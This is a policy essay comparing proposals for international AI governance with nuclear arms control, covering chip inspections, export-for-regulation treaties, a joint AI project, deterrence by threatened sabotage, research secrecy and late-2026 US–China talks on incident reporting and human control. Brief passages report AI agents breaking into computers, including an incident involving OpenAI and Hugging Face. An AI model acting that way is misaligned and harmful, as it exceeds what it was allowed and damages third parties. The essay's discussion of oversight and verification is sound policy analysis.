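If a company used 5 per cent of the chips in a declared data centre for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one chip used in the run (1 − 0.95^60). That is far better than their chance of noticing eight kilograms of plutonium missing from a large reprocessing plant. But the method relies on tamper-proof chips, which nobody has shown to work on a large scale.

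Hatz reports that Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control, thinks the problems with AI could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. This seems right for big data centres, but Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

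### Better algorithms and copied models

A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate continued, a threshold set today would soon miss a great deal:

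| Years after setting the threshold | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 |

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses. Eventually, the threshold would cover groups of chips too small for inspectors to find.

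Anyone who copies a finished model can skip the training, and a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has just enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights. Even if inspectors could account for every large data centre in the world, that would not help them find such a server.

Chip counts are therefore a fairly good way to check who is working at the frontier, and a treaty to limit the most powerful new models could rely on them. But they are a poor way to stop others from getting what the frontier developers had a few years earlier, so a treaty to prevent the spread of existing abilities could not rely on them.

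### An inspection agency

Altman and his colleagues wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict their release and require audits, which would give it much stronger powers than the IAEA has.

Most of the studies in Hatz's review doubt that governments could simply copy the IAEA, citing its trouble with enforcement, how fast AI changes and the large role of private companies. *AI Frontiers* argues that governments would do better to copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that many countries already have.

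The exemptions may be a bigger problem than any of these. Even with its exemptions, the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered dozens of countries that might have built a bomb. But most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that let those two countries decide what to show it would have very little left to inspect.

Boudreaux, whose work Hatz also reviews, explains why such a treaty might take a long time. He argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. He doubts that the leading AI powers will reach a similar agreement until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

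The inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other under New START may be a better model than the IAEA, because they applied to the strongest nuclear powers. AI Frontiers has also promoted the view that the two governments could do this without futuristic technology, by giving auditors full access to the main AI companies. Full access would settle most doubts about cheating, but it would also show a rival how the best models work, which is the old problem of inspections revealing too much.

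### Chips in return for regulation

Under Belfield's proposed treaty, an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI instead of sending inspectors into every company. Members would refuse to export advanced chips to countries without a certificate. O'Keefe modelled his plan on Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries outside the group.

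Enforcement is the best feature of this design because exporters can refuse to ship chips without waiting for a Security Council vote. But chips keep working for years, so a government could stockpile them before breaking its promises.

A chip treaty also depends on China still needing foreign chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, because it was building up its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, exporters will keep their influence for some time, though each sale they refuse gives China another reason to catch up. Companies can also use chips without owning them. On 16 November the American government tightened its rules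 to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced chips through data centres abroad, a route that CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* describes as a loophole in the existing controls.

China would probably see such a treaty as exclusive. When a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", as China News Service reported in Chinese. She was not talking about Belfield's plan, which would admit China if it regulated its developers well enough. But the Chinese government would surely want to know who controlled the certificates.

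The United States might not deserve a certificate either, since its main federal safeguard for frontier AI is a voluntary accord. The other members could in principle punish it too, because American companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States while relying on it for protection. So although the treaty would formally bind every member, it would mostly restrain countries that do not make chips.

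### Building it together

Emery-Xu and his colleagues consider a treaty they call NPT+, under which a few countries would have advanced AI, follow rules on how they use it and share the benefits. They worry that it would divide the world into haves and have-nots, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty. They therefore take seriously the more drastic alternative of international control, though they acknowledge that countries would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that it has no modern precedent.

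If a joint project alone were allowed to train AI models above a certain size, any other training run of that size would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed to solve the same problem in nuclear inspection this way.

Later versions are less ambitious. Belfield has suggested a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2025 that an AI project might learn from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. The United States began with a majority of the votes in Intelsat, and its share shrank as other countries became more involved. This is a realistic way to get the leading country to join, but from China's point of view it has the same flaw as the Baruch Plan, because China would have to stop its own work first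 and then wait for the American share to fall.

The 1946 plan would have spread the plants among countries to protect against seizure. This protection would also be weaker for software, because a government that seized one data centre might get a complete copy of the model. The project could prevent this by dividing the weights among several countries, though this would reduce speed somewhat.

No other organisation would have AI as powerful as the joint project's, so the project would need exceptionally strong oversight. The consultants of 1946 only partly solved the problem of overseeing such an organisation, and nobody has solved it for AI.

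### Threatening to sabotage rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, others would disrupt the project. They might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on the training run, then attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The threat would deter governments from seeking such power. The three think this situation already exists, and want to make it safer by making clear which actions would lead to which responses and by building data centres away from cities.

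This proposal to deter AI development by threatening sabotage does not require a treaty. It also does not lock in the leading country's advantage, because the country in second place can threaten to sabotage the leader's project. But nuclear deterrence discourages countries from using a weapon, while the threat of sabotage is meant to discourage them from building one. The closest nuclear precedents are the air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, which left inspectors with more to look for.

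The threat also requires each side to know how far the other has progressed. Satellites can detect a missile launch or a very large data centre, but not a better algorithm. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might attack needlessly.

Misbehaving AI agents make such a mistake more likely. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how the United States or China would convince the other that a break-in by its agents was not a deliberate attack. If both governments expected sabotage, an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would look like the start of it.

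Hatz describes a nearly opposite idea from Baum and colleagues, who suggest that countries could coexist fairly peacefully by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacked their AI infrastructure. Governments could not easily follow both suggestions.

Like other kinds of deterrence, sabotage would hold nobody to account, and the public on both sides would probably know very little about it. Wang, who has since become chief AI officer at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At best, the threat of sabotage gives governments more time to work on that problem.

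### Making AI research secret

A secrecy law would control ideas rather than chips. If Congress copied the rules on Restricted Data, officials could classify AI research done by private companies and universities, and anyone who published it could be punished. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, but they found that the US Constitution's protection of free speech poses serious obstacles.

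They expect courts to treat the parts of an AI system differently. Courts would probably protect training algorithms, because engineers write them partly for other people to read. In the 1990s a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program from his academic work. Model weights are machine instructions that humans can't read, so they probably have less protection. The government could therefore restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper on how to train one.

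American judges are especially reluctant to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the *New York Times* publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of proof. Mark and Scher take the standard to be "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought the hydrogen bomb article met it, but his ruling does not bind other courts, and in that case the government could point to bombs that had exploded. When Mark and Scher wrote, there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers. The break-ins of 2026 would help the government's argument, though an attack on a statistics website is far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

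Mark and Scher think courts would be more likely to accept a licensing system for releasing models, as long as it had four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a release;
- quick decisions;
- a right to challenge them in court;
- a duty on the government to justify each refusal.

Secrecy can work for a while. Mark and Scher cite a case from 1940, when American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would suit a reactor. But the secret helped mainly because German scientists got their own measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. AI researchers in many countries and companies work on the same problems, and American law could not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing.

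Of the five proposals, secrecy would damage oversight the most. Outside evaluators and worried employees would need the government's permission to describe what they found, much as Oppenheimer's committee did when it advised on the hydrogen bomb.

### Should domestic rules come first?

Each of these proposals except sabotage depends on governments knowing what their own developers are doing, which is the best argument for starting with domestic rules. The IAEA checks accounts that governments have already collected from their own plants, and an AI agency would have nothing to check if a country kept no register of its large data centres or training runs. Domestic rules are also useful by themselves. Hatz found that researchers who draw on nuclear power regulation are fairly optimistic about them. One of their ideas, "affirmative safety", would require a developer to show in advance that certain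 risks were below an agreed limit, so the regulator would not have to prove that a model was dangerous.

One objection to domestic rules is that they do not restrain other countries. Emery-Xu and his colleagues think national standards are less likely to hold when countries are racing, because each fears it will lose the lead if it is cautious. American officials have said much the same. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, and in November Bessent said this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

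Both sides are partly right, but about different kinds of rules. A rule that makes OpenAI report a break-in within 72 hours would barely slow the United States in a race with China, so there is no reason to wait for a treaty. A rule that stopped American companies from training more powerful models would be very hard to sustain unless China adopted the same limit and could prove it was complying. Governments could prepare for the second kind by keeping domestic records that foreign inspectors could later check.

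Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, applies the same logic to warnings between governments. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, the two governments would not know what had happened and could not use a hotline to warn each other.

### What the United States and China have agreed

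Talks between the two governments have begun, but they cover much less than any of these proposals. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to continue the dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A few days later, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported.

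The published terms do not define an incident, which could be a stolen model, a cyberattack using AI or a financial market crash. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they signed the first treaty limiting their missiles. The hotline shows that rivals can agree on warnings long before they agree on limits, though it did not cause the treaty. Defining what to report was easier for them than it would be for AI, because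 it is clear what counts as a nuclear explosion.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which Hatz summarises, suggests that this will be hard. Sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work, and each side risks revealing something sensitive. For example, a test for whether a model can attack a power grid contains information about how to attack one.

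Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen a week later. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They have not defined a "major" operation either. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, which the White House put in writing, to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

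Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change of position for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but its outcome is unclear.

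Few specialists expect much more soon. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. An agreed definition of an incident would be useful and would not require either country to give up any chips.
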